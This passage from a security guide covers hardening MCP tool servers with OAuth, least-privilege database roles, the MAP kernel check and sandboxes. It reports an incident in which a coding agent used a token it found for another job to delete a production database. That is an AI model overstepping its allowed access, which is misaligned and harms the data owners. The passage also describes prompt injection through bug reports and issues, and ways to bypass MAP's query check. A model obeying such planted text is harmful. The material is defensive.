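These flaws are worst in combination. One server that let AI tools edit documents and projects accepted an unregistered callback address and didn't require PKCE. An attacker could send a user a link containing the attacker's callback address and no PKCE challenge. Once the user approved, the authorization code went to the attacker, who could exchange it for a token without a verifier.

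The 119 servers aren't typical of all OAuth servers. Zhou and colleagues could automate their tests only on servers that offered dynamic registration, which were 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers they had found. They then dropped duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly and servers behind company access controls. The remaining 119 are 5% of the OAuth servers found, and they overrepresent dynamic registration, the registration method with the most flaws.

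Whether the top row of the table counts as a flaw also depends partly on definition, since open registration is meant to accept strangers, and an attacker still has to persuade a user to click and approve. Even without counting registration, 102 of the 119 servers had a flaw in PKCE or in the consent page, and those flaws are plain mistakes.

Client ID Metadata Documents would remove most of the problem in the top row. To fix the PKCE flaw, the authorization server has to refuse requests without a code challenge. Dana can't fix either problem from the configuration file, and the entry with just an address looks the same whether or not the server behind it is secure.

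### What stays outside OAuth

The host has to store the refresh token between sessions. On Linux, Claude Code stores it in an unencrypted file, so malware running as Dana can copy it and obtain fresh access tokens from another computer. The one-hour limit therefore gives little protection. Rotation should reveal the theft once Dana's host tries its outdated copy, but that could take two weeks if Dana is on holiday with the laptop switched off. Dana is still better off than with the old tracker token, because the stolen token works for only one service and the authorization server can revoke it.

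Many services don't offer OAuth, which Trail of Bits gave as the reason so many MCP servers ask for long-lived API keys. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes companies where a data warehouse supports OAuth, an automation system accepts only a fixed key and a monitoring server needs no login. An agent that works unattended overnight also has nobody to approve access in a browser, so it usually runs under a service account with its own credentials. A company can put a remote server with OAuth in front of a key-only service, but the key is then stored on that server, where a break-in exposes it.

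Dana's other two servers don't change, because the MCP authorization procedure doesn't cover local servers. The file server needs no credential, and the database server still gets its password from the keychain wrapper.

The sign-in procedure also gives attackers a new target, because the host fetches and opens addresses that an unknown server supplies. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) describes the most serious case so far. `mcp-remote` is a small local program that lets hosts without built-in support for remote servers connect to them. During sign-in, it took the login page's address from the server's metadata and had the operating system open it without checking that it was an ordinary web address.

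On Windows, the address went through PowerShell, a command interpreter, which ran any command hidden in the address. On macOS and Linux, an attacker could start programs but had less control over what they did. The user only had to connect to a malicious server, or to a legitimate one over unencrypted HTTP while an attacker on the same network altered the traffic. The command ran when the login page should have appeared, so the user had no chance to refuse.

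The flaw, CVE-2025-6514, has a severity score of 9.6 out of 10 and affects `mcp-remote` versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15. Version 0.1.16 fixes it. Dana doesn't need `mcp-remote`, because Claude Code connects to remote servers directly, but an old configuration file may still use `npx` to start a pinned version from before the fix.

Hosts that run in a data center face a related risk. A malicious MCP server can claim that its metadata file is at an internal address, such as the one where cloud machines collect their credentials. The host then requests that address from inside the company's network, and an error message may reveal details of the response to the attacker. Under the MCP guidance, such hosts should accept only HTTPS addresses, block private address ranges and apply the same checks to every redirect.

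## How much should each credential be allowed to do?

Dana's database password is now in the keychain, so a commit can't publish it, but it still belongs to an administrator account. If a planted instruction misleads the model, or the database server has a bug, the server can delete the orders table, and the database will accept the command because the login is valid. To limit such damage, Dana has to apply least privilege, the rule that a credential gets only the access its task needs.

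### A token for domain names that could delete a database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI incident monitor entry, identifies the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 and reports a 30-hour outage. According to Railway, the cloud platform that hosted the database, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found a Railway token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). The token was genuine, so Railway carried out the request as it would one from a deployment script.

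Somebody had created that token only to manage custom domain names, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such cases. Its entry blames Railway for giving every command-line token full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, and that this one had the broadest scope, which covers the whole account.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Railway's narrower tokens work in fewer places, but Abdelwahab mentions no limit on what they can do there, except for outside applications that use OAuth. A project token created for domain names might therefore still have been able to delete that project's database.

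Abdelwahab writes that Railway later recovered all the data, although the OECD entry lists significant data loss. Railway also changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. The delay helps even when a token has to permit deletion, because no scope can be set to allow sensible deletions and block mistaken ones.

### Database servers that ask for too much

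In *MAP*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how often MCP servers request more database access than they use. They searched 10,862 server records from two public collections, found 272 servers for databases that use SQL (the standard database query language), and obtained the code for 254 of them.

The researchers compared the account specified in each server's setup instructions with the SQL operations in its code. They sorted both into three classes: reading data, changing data and administering the database. If the instructions specified an account that could change data but the code only read it, the researchers classified the server as over-privileged.

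| Finding | Servers | Share of 254 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions request a higher class than the code uses | 207 | 81.5% |
| Instructions request root, superuser or all privileges | 47 | 18.5% |
| The same request, although the code only reads and inserts | 31 | 12.2% |
| Repository contains hardcoded database credentials | 46 | 18.1% |

The recommended setup for one server used a superuser account to read three tables of metadata. Excluding placeholders, the hardcoded credentials included 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings.

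The 81.5% figure may be too high for general query tools. Dana's `run_query` tool passes on whatever SQL the model writes, so its code may contain no commands that change data, even if many users rely on it to make changes. The comparison covers only operations visible in the code, so it would count a request for write access as excessive. The 47 requests for root, superuser or all privileges are harder to justify, because even a tool that runs arbitrary queries rarely needs to manage accounts or bypass every permission check. Both figures describe what the instructions request, but a careful user can supply an account with fewer privileges.

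Ma and colleagues also demonstrated the danger by giving an administrator's credential to a reporting server that was only supposed to read data. The server's normal query worked. They then added hostile text to the material the agent was working from, and the agent chose an administrative operation. The database accepted it and deleted a table of user names and email addresses. Its log recorded an ordinary command from an authorized account. The demonstration shows what such a credential permits, but not how often hostile text would lead a model to choose such an operation.

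### A ceiling for each process

Ma and colleagues' remedy, also called MAP, leaves the credential alone and limits the server process that uses it. An operator gives each process a ceiling, which is the highest class of operation its job requires:

| Class | Commands it adds |
|---|---|
| Read-only | `SELECT` |
| Write | `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` |
| Admin | `CREATE`, `DROP`, `ALTER`, `TRUNCATE` |

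MAP allows an operation only if its class doesn't exceed the ceiling:

```
read-only < write < admin

allow  if and only if  class(operation) ≤ ceiling(process)
```

The comparison has to include equality, as it does in MAP's algorithm and test results. With a strict "less than", a read-only process couldn't read anything, and no process could perform an admin operation.

The check runs in the Linux kernel, at the point where a process sends data over a network connection. MAP first checks whether it monitors the process and whether the connection leads to a known database. If both are true, it copies up to 512 bytes of the query, finds the first SQL keyword and compares that keyword's class with the ceiling. MAP treats any keyword it doesn't recognize as admin. If the class is above the ceiling, the send fails and the database never receives the command.

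Where the check runs matters because several servers often share one database account, so the database can't identify which server sent a command. Ordinary operating-system controls can identify the process, but they don't distinguish a query that reads a table from one that deletes it. A check inside the server would have access to both the process's identity and the query, but an attacker who took over the server could disable the check.

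In controlled tests, Ma and colleagues tried eight SQL commands under each of the three ceilings, sending 1,000 queries each to MySQL and PostgreSQL. MAP correctly allowed or blocked every query, and none of the blocked commands appeared in the database logs. It also blocked the table deletion from the demonstration.

The researchers then tested real servers and got 123 of the 254 to run. They gave each the lowest ceiling that covered the operations in its code, and the normal operations they tried still worked. Thirty-one of these servers had hardcoded credentials. Under a read-only ceiling, none of the 31 could change data or delete a table, even with a valid root login.

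MAP increased the average query time by 28 microseconds, or 4.4%, and the 99th-percentile time by 725 microseconds. A person waiting for an agent wouldn't notice these delays, since the model takes far longer to write a query than MAP takes to check it. Median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries per second, which could matter on a server that handles many users at once.

### What the ceiling lets through

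The three classes are coarse. `DELETE` counts as a write, so a process with a write ceiling can't drop the orders table but can delete every row in it. Of the runnable servers whose instructions requested root or similar powers, 22 received a write ceiling although their code only read and inserted data, and another 11 received an admin ceiling, which blocks nothing. MAP also has no per-table rules, so a read-only process can read customers' addresses as well as order numbers if the database account permits it.

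Judging a query by its first keyword can understate or overstate the privileges it needs. PostgreSQL accepts several statements in one simple query message, so a message that begins with a harmless `SELECT` could continue with a deletion. Many legitimate reporting queries begin with `WITH`, which isn't on MAP's list and therefore counts as admin. MAP also inspects only certain message types and lets other traffic pass, and many database libraries use a different type for queries with separate parameters.

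A compromised server may also be able to get around the check by starting another process, passing it the credential, and sending the command from there. The new process doesn't automatically inherit the server's ceiling, and MAP ignores processes it doesn't monitor, so this could work unless the operator's rules also cover the new process.

MAP's design assumes that the tool server and the database run on the same host, and its tests used local databases. This is already an obstacle for Dana, whose tool server runs on a laptop while the shop's database is at `db.shop.example`.

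### A separate account for each server

Ma and colleagues call a separate, minimal database account for each server a strong baseline. Their objection is practical: somebody has to coordinate accounts and permissions between the server and the database, and many teams reuse an existing login instead. For a shop with one database server entry, the coordination takes a few minutes. The shop's administrator runs these commands once:

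```sql
CREATE ROLE agent_orders LOGIN;
GRANT CONNECT ON DATABASE shop TO agent_orders;
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA public TO agent_orders;
GRANT SELECT ON orders, order_items TO agent_orders;
GRANT SELECT (id, name) ON customers TO agent_orders;
```

The first line creates the account, which PostgreSQL calls a role. The next two let it connect and look up tables in the `public` schema, the part of the database where the shop keeps its tables. The fourth gives it read access to two tables, and the last to two columns of a third, so the agent can find a customer's name but not the address. The administrator then sets a password with the `\password` command in `psql`, PostgreSQL's command-line program, which keeps the password out of the command history. Dana stores it in the keychain in place of the old one and changes the user name in the launch arguments:

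```diff
-  "postgresql://admin@db.shop.example:5432/shop"
+  "postgresql://agent_orders@db.shop.example:5432/shop"
```

If the model now sends the server a request to delete the orders table, PostgreSQL rejects it. According to the PostgreSQL manual page *GRANT*, only a table's owner can drop it, and nobody can grant that right separately. Superusers bypass all these checks, so the new role must not be a superuser.

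Some shortcuts grant more access than they seem to. An administrator might give the role access to the whole `customers` table and then revoke access to the address column, but the revocation has no effect because the original grant remains in force. PostgreSQL's *Predefined Roles* describes a role, `pg_read_all_data`, that saves typing but can read every table in every schema, including any that hold password hashes or salaries.

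The new role also has a few permissions that nobody explicitly gave it. *Privileges*, a PostgreSQL manual chapter that begriffs open source hosts as plain text, explains that every role may by default create temporary tables and call functions. Calling a function is usually harmless, but an administrator can write one that runs with its owner's rights. If the shop has such a function for cancelling orders, the agent could call it from a `SELECT` query, so the administrator should revoke the default permission that lets every role call it.

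The table compares the two remedies for Dana's database, supposing that MAP could run there:

| What an attacker tries | Admin account | Admin account with a read-only MAP ceiling | `agent_orders` account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the orders table | Works | Blocked | Blocked |
| Delete every order | Works | Blocked | Blocked |
| Read customers' addresses | Works | Works | Blocked |
| Use the stolen password from another program | Full access | Full access | Can read only the granted data |

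The restricted account does better in the last two rows, and it needs no software in the kernel. MAP is most useful where a company can't easily separate the accounts, such as when ten old services share one login and nobody knows what access each one needs. It can also serve as a second barrier if an administrator later gives `agent_orders` too much access by mistake, because the read-only ceiling still blocks changes that MAP recognizes.

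### Scopes that grow on request

Dana's tracker token comes from OAuth, so its scopes limit what the agent can do with it. The Model Context Protocol specification advises hosts to request only the scopes they need, but the server largely determines which scopes those are. When the server rejects the host's first request, it can specify the required scopes, such as `issues:read`, and the host then requests those. If it specifies none, the host requests every scope the server publishes as supported.

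A server that publishes its full list of scopes can cause a host to request deletion rights for a user who only wants to read bug reports. The Model Context Protocol security guidance lists this as a common mistake, along with using wildcard scopes such as `*` and bundling unrelated permissions to avoid later prompts. A broad token is also hard to revoke, because doing so stops every task that uses it.

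The recommended alternative is to start with a small set of low-risk scopes and add others when a task requires them, a procedure called step-up authorization. Suppose Dana asks the agent to close a bug report. The token permits only reading, so the tracker's MCP server responds:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="issues:write"
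```

The host adds the new scope to those it requested before and opens the browser. If Dana approves, it receives a token for both and tries again:

```
requested before    issues:read
server asks for     issues:write
host requests       issues:read issues:write
```

The middle step used to go wrong. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally tested the procedure with an example client from the official TypeScript library. The client replaced the old scope instead of adding to it, so when it gained permission to change data, it lost permission to read. The next read failed, the client requested the read scope again and lost the write scope, and the browser kept opening as the cycle repeated.

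The earlier specification called for servers to repeat the scopes a client already had, but didn't specify whether clients should combine them. Soormally argued that the server should name only what the current operation needs and that the client should keep track of the rest. The July 2026 revision contains that rule. Under the revision, hosts should also limit retries, and servers should ask for all the scopes an operation needs at once, so that one task doesn't open several consent pages in a row.

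None of this works unless the host supports step-up. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user reports that Cursor showed the error but offered no way to approve the missing scope, so the user had to log out and sign in again. In *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer found that OpenAI's instructions for building apps differed from the MCP rules on this point. A server developer who encounters such hosts may well request every scope at the first sign-in.

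Even when step-up works as intended, it only adds scopes and doesn't remove them. After Dana approves `issues:write` to close one report, later tokens will normally include it, so the agent can change reports next week without asking. To return to read-only access, Dana has to revoke the authorization and sign in again. Shen and colleagues describe a similar build-up on the server side, where developers request more scopes for new features but don't remove the old ones when a feature disappears.

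### Tokens for code hosts

Dana may later want the agent to read the shop's GitHub repositories through another tool server. GitHub offers two kinds of personal access token. A classic token with the common `repo` scope can read and change every repository its owner can. With a fine-grained token, the owner selects individual repositories and sets read or write access separately for code, issues and other areas.

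Kiro's *Best practices*, a security guide from the makers of a coding editor, recommends the fine-grained kind, limited to the repositories the server needs. For an agent that reviews the shop's website, Dana could choose:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Repositories | `shop-website` only |
| Code | Read |
| Issues | Read |
| Everything else | No access |
| Expiry | 30 days |

Restricting the token to one repository is especially useful when strangers can write to that repository. Suppose somebody posts an issue on the public `shop-website` repository telling the agent to fetch files from the shop's private accounting repository. The tool server could fetch them with a classic token, but with the token above, GitHub would reject the request even if the model followed the instruction.

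A narrow token also limits what an agent can do with tools that the host can't hide. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools and that most hosts give users no easy way to choose a safe subset. Almost all hosts also accept new tools when a server adds them. If an update adds a tool for deleting repositories, Dana's agent may receive it immediately, but every call will fail because the token doesn't permit deletion. Switching off the tool in the host would prevent the model from calling it but wouldn't restrict a thief who had copied a broad token.

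Even narrow credentials can be dangerous together. As Shen and colleagues point out, an attacker who misleads an agent gains the combined abilities of all its tools. The `agent_orders` account can only read orders, and a token with `issues:write` can only edit bug reports. An agent with both could copy customers' names and orders into a bug report that outsiders can read. Dana therefore has to consider the credentials together, and has good reason to keep the tracker token at `issues:read` while the agent can look up customer data.

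### Extra prompts and broken tasks

Narrow permissions take time and require the user's attention, because each step-up request opens a consent page. The MCP specification warns that badly chosen scopes may require frequent interaction. Long lists of scopes aren't better, since the security guidance notes that users decline dialogs that list too many.

People are also poor judges of such requests, as Yan's experiment with a simulated agent showed. A step-up prompt is a weaker barrier than making a permission unavailable to the agent. It makes most sense for actions that Dana needs occasionally and would recognize, such as closing a report. If the agent needs a scope every day, requesting it at the first sign-in saves prompts. If the agent never needs to delete a project, the authorization server shouldn't offer it a scope that allows deletion.

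Agents that run overnight have nobody to approve a step-up. The MCP specification allows a program acting on its own behalf to abort the request when a scope is missing, so the operator has to grant everything the job needs beforehand. A trial run helps identify those needs. MAP has an audit mode for the same purpose, which lets every operation through but records those it would have blocked.

Database permissions also become outdated as the database changes. If the shop adds a `refunds` table in March, `agent_orders` can't read it, and the agent's reports may omit refunds or fail with a permission error. PostgreSQL's *ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES* describes a command that sets permissions for future tables. An administrator could use it to let the agent read every new table in the schema. That would prevent these problems, but if somebody added a table of staff salaries in June, the agent could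 read that too. For a small shop, running a new `GRANT` after each relevant change is safer and takes less than a minute.

To avoid the temptation to switch back to the administrator account after a few such errors, Dana can create a second account for the rare tasks that change orders, with `UPDATE` permission on only the necessary columns. Its password shouldn't stay in the laptop's keychain between those tasks, because an agent that can run commands could look it up there, just as the agent in the PocketOS case found a token created for another job.

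## How can the server process be confined?

The `agent_orders` account limits what Dana's database server can do to the shop's data, but nothing yet limits what the server can do on Dana's laptop. The two remaining local servers, the database server and the file server, run as ordinary programs under Dana's account, so each can open nearly every file that Dana can.

### What approving a tool call leaves open

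The servers have this ambient authority regardless of their task. The database server needs only its own code and one network connection, but a hostile version could also read Dana's SSH keys and steal the tracker's OAuth token from the file where Claude Code stores it.

Approving tool calls one by one doesn't reduce this access. When Claude Code prompts Dana to approve a call to `run_query`, it shows the tool's name and arguments. If she agrees, the host sends a message to a process that has been running with full access since the session began. The prompt controls whether the host sends that message, but it doesn't limit which files the process opens. The process could have opened them before the prompt appeared.

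In July 2025, Li, Li and colleagues published the first large survey of what servers do with this freedom, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*. They downloaded the code of 2,562 servers from the directory MCP Market. Their program parsed the code and compared its function calls with a list of sensitive operations.

| Resource | Example | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Opening a connection | 1,438 | 56.1% |
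| System | Starting another program | 1,237 | 48.3% |
| Files | Reading or writing a file | 613 | 23.9% |
| Memory | Loading a library of machine code | 25 | 1.0% |

Most of the uses counted here are probably legitimate. An issue-tracker server, for example, has to open network connections. The low figure for files suggests that many servers would work with hardly any access to the user's documents. That figure may be too low, though, because the program skipped outside libraries and couldn't follow what a server does through other programs.

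Li and colleagues also conclude that less popular servers make more dangerous calls, since servers with 0 to 10 stars on GitHub account for 1,837 "API calls." But the totals for all star ranges add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers in the survey. The 1,837 is therefore the number of unpopular servers. Dividing each count by the number of servers in its range gives a different picture:

| GitHub stars | Servers | Use files | Use the network | Use system functions |
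|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 20% | 59% | 45% |
| 11–100 | 504 | 24% | 48% | 47% |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 52% | 47% | 68% |
| Over 1,000 | 57 | 67% | 74% | 93% |

Popular servers open files and start programs more often than unpopular ones, probably because they are larger projects with more features. So the difference doesn't make them more dangerous, but a server's popularity doesn't justify running it without limits.

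### Tools that reach beyond their job

A count of function calls can't separate necessary access from excessive access. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *My Credentials, Please*, try to draw that line for each tool. They study honest servers with a flaw that lets an attacker reach files the tool has no reason to touch. The attacker doesn't need to change the server, only to influence a tool's arguments, for example through a web page that the agent reads. The researchers call the flaw filesystem capability laundering and define it as follows:

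```
Reach(t)     every file access that tool t can make
             when an attacker influences its arguments
B(t; d)      the file access that t's description and the setup d justify

laundering   Reach(t) ⊈ B(t; d)
```

The last line means that the tool can reach at least one file outside the justified boundary. The setup `d` includes the server's version, its launch settings and the folder the user has chosen to work in. The setup matters because the same access can be proper for one tool and a flaw in another. A general file tool may have permission to read any folder, while a tool for one code repository has no reason to read files outside it.

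Few servers state their boundary, so the researchers' program, MCP-FSD, has to infer it:

1. It collects folders from the launch settings, such as the working directory and any argument that names a root folder.
2. It finds the tool arguments that hold paths.
3. A language model drafts a list of permitted folders from this information and the tool's description.
4. The program adds folders that the source code visibly needs, such as those with its libraries.
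5. It divides the result into folders the tool may change and folders it may only read.

MCP-FSD then plants a fake credential outside the boundary and a harmless file inside it, and runs three tests. Anthropic's Git server shows how the tests work. Its `git_add` tool stages files, or prepares them for the next commit. The tool passed the list of files to a library without checking that they were in the repository. An attacker could get the agent to name a file elsewhere on the machine, and Git would store a copy of its contents. A second tool, `git_diff_staged`, then returned those contents in an ordinary comparison.

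| Test | Sandbox | File requested | Required result | Result for the Git server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack works on an open machine | Off | The fake credential | The reply contains it | The comparison showed it |
| Normal use works when confined | On | The harmless file | Success, with nothing blocked | Success |
| The attack fails when confined | On | The fake credential | The reply doesn't contain it | The system denied permission |

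An approval prompt would have shown the unusual path in the first call, but only the repository in the second. Version 2026.1.14 fixed the flaw by leaving staging to the Git program, which rejects files outside the repository. Version 2025.12.17 had repaired earlier path checks in the same server but was still vulnerable.

A related flaw shows why a path check on each call may not be enough. The server's `git_init` tool could create a repository in any folder the user could write to, including the one with the user's SSH keys. Later calls could then stage and display the keys without leaving that repository. Anthropic removed the tool in version 2025.9.25.

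### What the 16.4% counts

Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries, but most dropped out before any test:

| Stage | Number | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogued | 21,097 | Servers |
| Selected as local and open source | 7,222 | Servers |
| Triaged by the language model | 4,806 | Servers |
| File access that the category doesn't suggest | 787 | Servers |
| Flagged in the separate code scan | 2,818 of 4,292 | Servers |
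| Confirmed by all three tests | 150 | Pairs of a tool and a boundary |

The 787 servers are 16.4% of those triaged. A language model read each server's tool descriptions, assigned categories and noted any sign of file access. The 787 are the servers that showed such a sign but didn't get the "FileSystem" category. A memory server that saves its notes to disk would count, although saving them is its job. Huang and colleagues use the figure only to decide where to look more closely. They had no independently labeled set of servers to check it against, so its accuracy is unknown even for screening.

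The 150 confirmed cases are much stronger evidence. In 136 of them, the reply to the unconfined attack contained the planted secret word for word. The other 14 were confirmed by other traces, such as a changed file. A plain path was enough in 144 cases, and the remaining six needed a valid file of some type, such as a Word document, with the path inside. Only 38 cases required bypassing an existing check, so most apparently had no check.

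Dividing 150 by 4,806 wouldn't give a rate of vulnerable servers, because one server can contribute several tools. The tests also begin with the harmful call, so they don't measure how often an attacker could get an agent to make it. A reported case is a flaw only if the inferred boundary is right. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how often the inferred boundaries are right, and one that is too narrow would cause legitimate access to be reported as a vulnerability.

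The tests show that confinement can work for many real tools, at least with one normal request each and on macOS, where the researchers ran them. They don't support the researchers' conclusion that operating-system isolation reliably stops these attacks without disturbing normal use, because a case was counted only if it passed the second and third tests. Any case in which a sandbox broke a tool or failed to stop an attack would be missing from the 150.

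They reported 13 findings to developers. Both Git flaws received CVE numbers and fixes, although another researcher had reported the `git_init` flaw first. Fixes or CVE numbers for the others were still pending when the paper appeared.

### Why "roots" were never a boundary

MCP's roots feature looks like protection against such access. It lets a host give a server a list of the folders the host treats as relevant to the current work. According to Anthropic, Claude Code answers a request for roots with the folder where the session started and any others the user has added.

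The list of roots only gives information to the server process, which already has the user's full access and can ignore the list. Model Context Protocol's *client concepts* (2025) says that servers "SHOULD respect root boundaries" and explains that the rule isn't stricter because the host can't control the server's code. Roots could keep a well-written server from accessing the wrong folder by accident. For security, the same page refers readers to file permissions and sandboxes.

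The July 2026 revision deprecates roots. Van Gent's *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* (2026) argues that few hosts and servers used roots, that they were less useful because they were voluntary, and that there are clearer ways to tell a server which folder to use. It adds that roots reveal part of the user's folder structure, which could help a server reach folders outside them. According to Model Context Protocol's *Roots* (2026), the feature will stay in the specification until at least late July 2027, as will dynamic client registration.

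Developers should now pass folders as tool arguments or in the server's configuration, but these don't enforce anything either. The folder in Dana's `args` restricts the file server only as long as the server's own check works. Users therefore lose no real protection when roots are removed, and they can no longer mistake roots for protection.

Huang and colleagues propose a field in the tool list where each tool would declare the files it needs. The host could show this declaration to the user and, unlike with roots, use a sandbox to enforce it. However, the host gets the tool list only after the server has started, so it would have to start the server under strict limits and perhaps restart it with the approved ones.

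### Ways to confine a server

Some common precautions only reduce accidents. A narrow working directory determines where a server looks for `notes.txt`, but the server can still open any file by its full path. A cleaned environment keeps the host's keys out of the variables the server inherits, but it doesn't stop the server from reading keys in files or in Dana's other processes.

A real boundary has to come from the operating system. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a process give up access to everything except chosen folders. The process can't undo this, and every program it starts inherits the limits. On macOS, Seatbelt restricts a process to the files and connections permitted in a written profile. Bubblewrap, another Linux tool, gives a program its own view of the file system, which can leave out other folders. Since the kernel enforces the limits when the process opens a file,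 a mistake in the server's path check no longer exposes the rest of the disk.

A container packages a program with its own file system but still uses the host machine's kernel. The user decides which folders to share with it. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it gives the strongest separation but takes the most effort to set up. Either one protects much less if the user shares the whole home directory with it.

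It also matters which program runs inside the sandbox. Docker offers a free sandbox that isolates a whole coding agent, but according to Docker's *MCP gateway*, local servers added through the gateway run on the user's machine, outside that sandbox. A sandboxed agent can therefore still send requests to an unconfined file server on that machine.

Limiting a server's network access makes stolen data harder to send out. A file server needs no network, so the user can block its access completely. For other servers, the user can list permitted addresses, but a permitted service may accept data from anyone. In a post about how Anthropic contains its agents, Willison (2026) mentions a leak through `api.anthropic.com/v1/files`, an address for uploading files to Anthropic. An agent that needs Anthropic's service must be able to reach that domain, and an attacker can also have an account there.

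### What the main hosts do by default

The Model Context Protocol security guidance recommends that hosts start local servers in a sandbox with minimal access and let users grant more. The main hosts don't do this by default. Several have a sandbox, but it is designed for the shell commands the agent runs.

| Host | What the built-in sandbox covers | Local tool servers by default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Shell commands, once the user turns it on | Outside the sandbox |
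| VS Code | Individual tool servers, once the user turns it on; macOS and Linux only | Outside the sandbox |
| Cursor | Shell commands | Outside the sandbox |
| Codex | Commands that the model generates | Not stated |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and Anthropic says local servers run "with your full access" even when it is on. The user can confine the servers by running Claude Code and its servers together inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which uses Seatbelt or Bubblewrap.

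In Cursor, a call to a tool server that doesn't match a list of approved tools goes to a classifier, a small model that judges whether the call is safe. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the sandbox only as a layer for shell commands. Since October 2026, users can require approval before the agent reads files outside the project. That setting covers the agent's own reads, searches and sandboxed commands, so it doesn't stop a tool server from opening a file.

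OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes Codex's sandbox as a limit on commands that the model generates. A server's launch command comes from the configuration rather than the model, so the limit may not apply to it.

Of the four, VS Code comes closest to the guidance, because a user can confine one server by adding `sandboxEnabled` and a few rules to its entry. The user lists which writes and network access the server is allowed, but can only restrict reading by listing what the server may not read. Someone who blocks `~/.ssh` but forgets the folder with cloud credentials leaves those credentials readable. The option also works only in VS Code's own file format, so it would have no effect in a shared `.mcp.json` like Dana's.

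### Confining Dana's file server

Dana uses Claude Code on Linux, so the sandbox runtime is the obvious choice. According to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, the runtime's `srt` command can wrap a single server. If it wrapped the whole session instead, the agent and all its servers would share one set of limits, and the file server would get the network access that the agent needs.

Dana installs the file server among the project's packages, as with the issue tracker earlier, and replaces its entry:

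```json
"files": {
  "command": "srt",
  "args": ["--settings", "/home/dana/.config/files-sandbox.json",
    "node",
    "node_modules/@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem/dist/index.js",
    "/home/dana/shop"]
}
```

The last argument now names the project folder instead of the home directory. The paths exist only on Dana's laptop, so Dana moves this entry from the shared file to Claude Code's local scope. The settings file contains the limits:

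```json
{
  "filesystem": {
    "denyRead": ["/home/dana"],
    "allowRead": ["/home/dana/shop"],
    "allowWrite": ["/home/dana/shop"],
    "denyWrite": ["/home/dana/shop/node_modules"]
  },
  "network": { "allowedDomains": [], "deniedDomains": [] }
}
```

The first two rules hide the home directory except for the project. This is safer than VS Code's approach, because Dana doesn't have to remember every folder with secrets in it. Some version managers install Node.js in the home directory, in which case Dana has to make the Node.js folder readable too. The empty list of allowed domains leaves the server without network access.

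The rule about `node_modules` protects the code of the project's packages, some of which runs outside this sandbox. If a hostile file server could write to that folder, it might change the code of another server, which Claude Code would later start with full access. The runtime protects some similar files by default, including the project's `.mcp.json` and the scripts that Git runs automatically.

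Naming the settings file in the entry is also a precaution, because the runtime refuses to start if it can't find a file named this way. If Dana relied on the default location and the file there was missing, the runtime would start with its built-in rules, which limit writing and block the network. Dana then couldn't tell from a successful start whether Dana's own reading rules were in force.

Hiding files isn't enough to keep a server away from Dana's keyring, because the keyring accepts requests through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. On Linux, the runtime blocks such sockets with an additional filter. Anthropic treats this filter as optional in Claude Code's own sandbox, so Dana should check that it is present.

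| What the file server might do | Original entry | Narrower folder in `args` | Narrower folder and sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return an SSH key when the agent asks for it | Works | The server refuses | The server refuses |
| Return the key because of a faulty path check | Works without a fault | Works | Blocked |
| Read other servers' tokens, if its code is hostile | Works | Works | Blocked |
| Send project files to an outside address | Works | Works | Blocked |
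| Return project files to the agent | Works | Works | Works |
| Change the shop's source code | Works | Works | Works, except in protected places |

The last two rows describe the server's job. A `.env` file in the project folder would still be readable, so secrets have to stay out of that folder. If the server wrote harmful code into the shop's program, that code would run with Dana's full access the next time Dana tested it. Reviewing changes before running them reduces this risk. If the agent only needs to read the project, Dana can remove the folder from `allowWrite`.

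The database server is harder to confine this way because on Linux the runtime sends network traffic through a proxy, which many PostgreSQL libraries can't use. Dana could instead run the server in a container with a firewall that permits only connections to `db.shop.example` on port 5432. The keychain wrapper would have to run outside the container and pass the password in, because the server inside shouldn't be able to reach the keyring.

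### Misuse of a credential the server needs

Suppose Dana does all this. The database server can now read nothing but its own code, and it can connect only to the shop's database, with the password for `agent_orders`. Then a customer writes a bug report that contains hidden instructions, and the agent reads it through the tracker:

```
agent            calls run_query for all customers' names and orders
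database server  connects to db.shop.example          permitted address
database         accepts the agent_orders password    valid login
database server  returns the rows to the agent        normal reply
agent            passes them on through another tool  outside this sandbox
```

The sandbox would not block any of these steps, because the server opens no forbidden file, contacts no forbidden address and uses its credential for the purpose Dana gave it. A query that Dana wanted and one that an attacker wanted produce the same kind of connection, so a file sandbox can't distinguish them. A hostile server could do similar harm without any planted text by running extra queries and hiding the results in its replies.

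The damage here is limited by the database role, which can't change orders or read addresses, and the tracker token, which can only read bug reports.

An approval prompt might still catch a strange query if Dana read it carefully. In VS Code, however, turning on a server's sandbox makes the editor approve that server's tool calls without a prompt. VS Code's *Extending agents with MCP servers* gives the example of a browser server that can work without a prompt at every step because the sandbox isolates it from the user's machine. That isolation protects files on the laptop but not data behind a login, so a VS Code user who sandboxes a database server should first replace an administrator's password with one for a restricted account.
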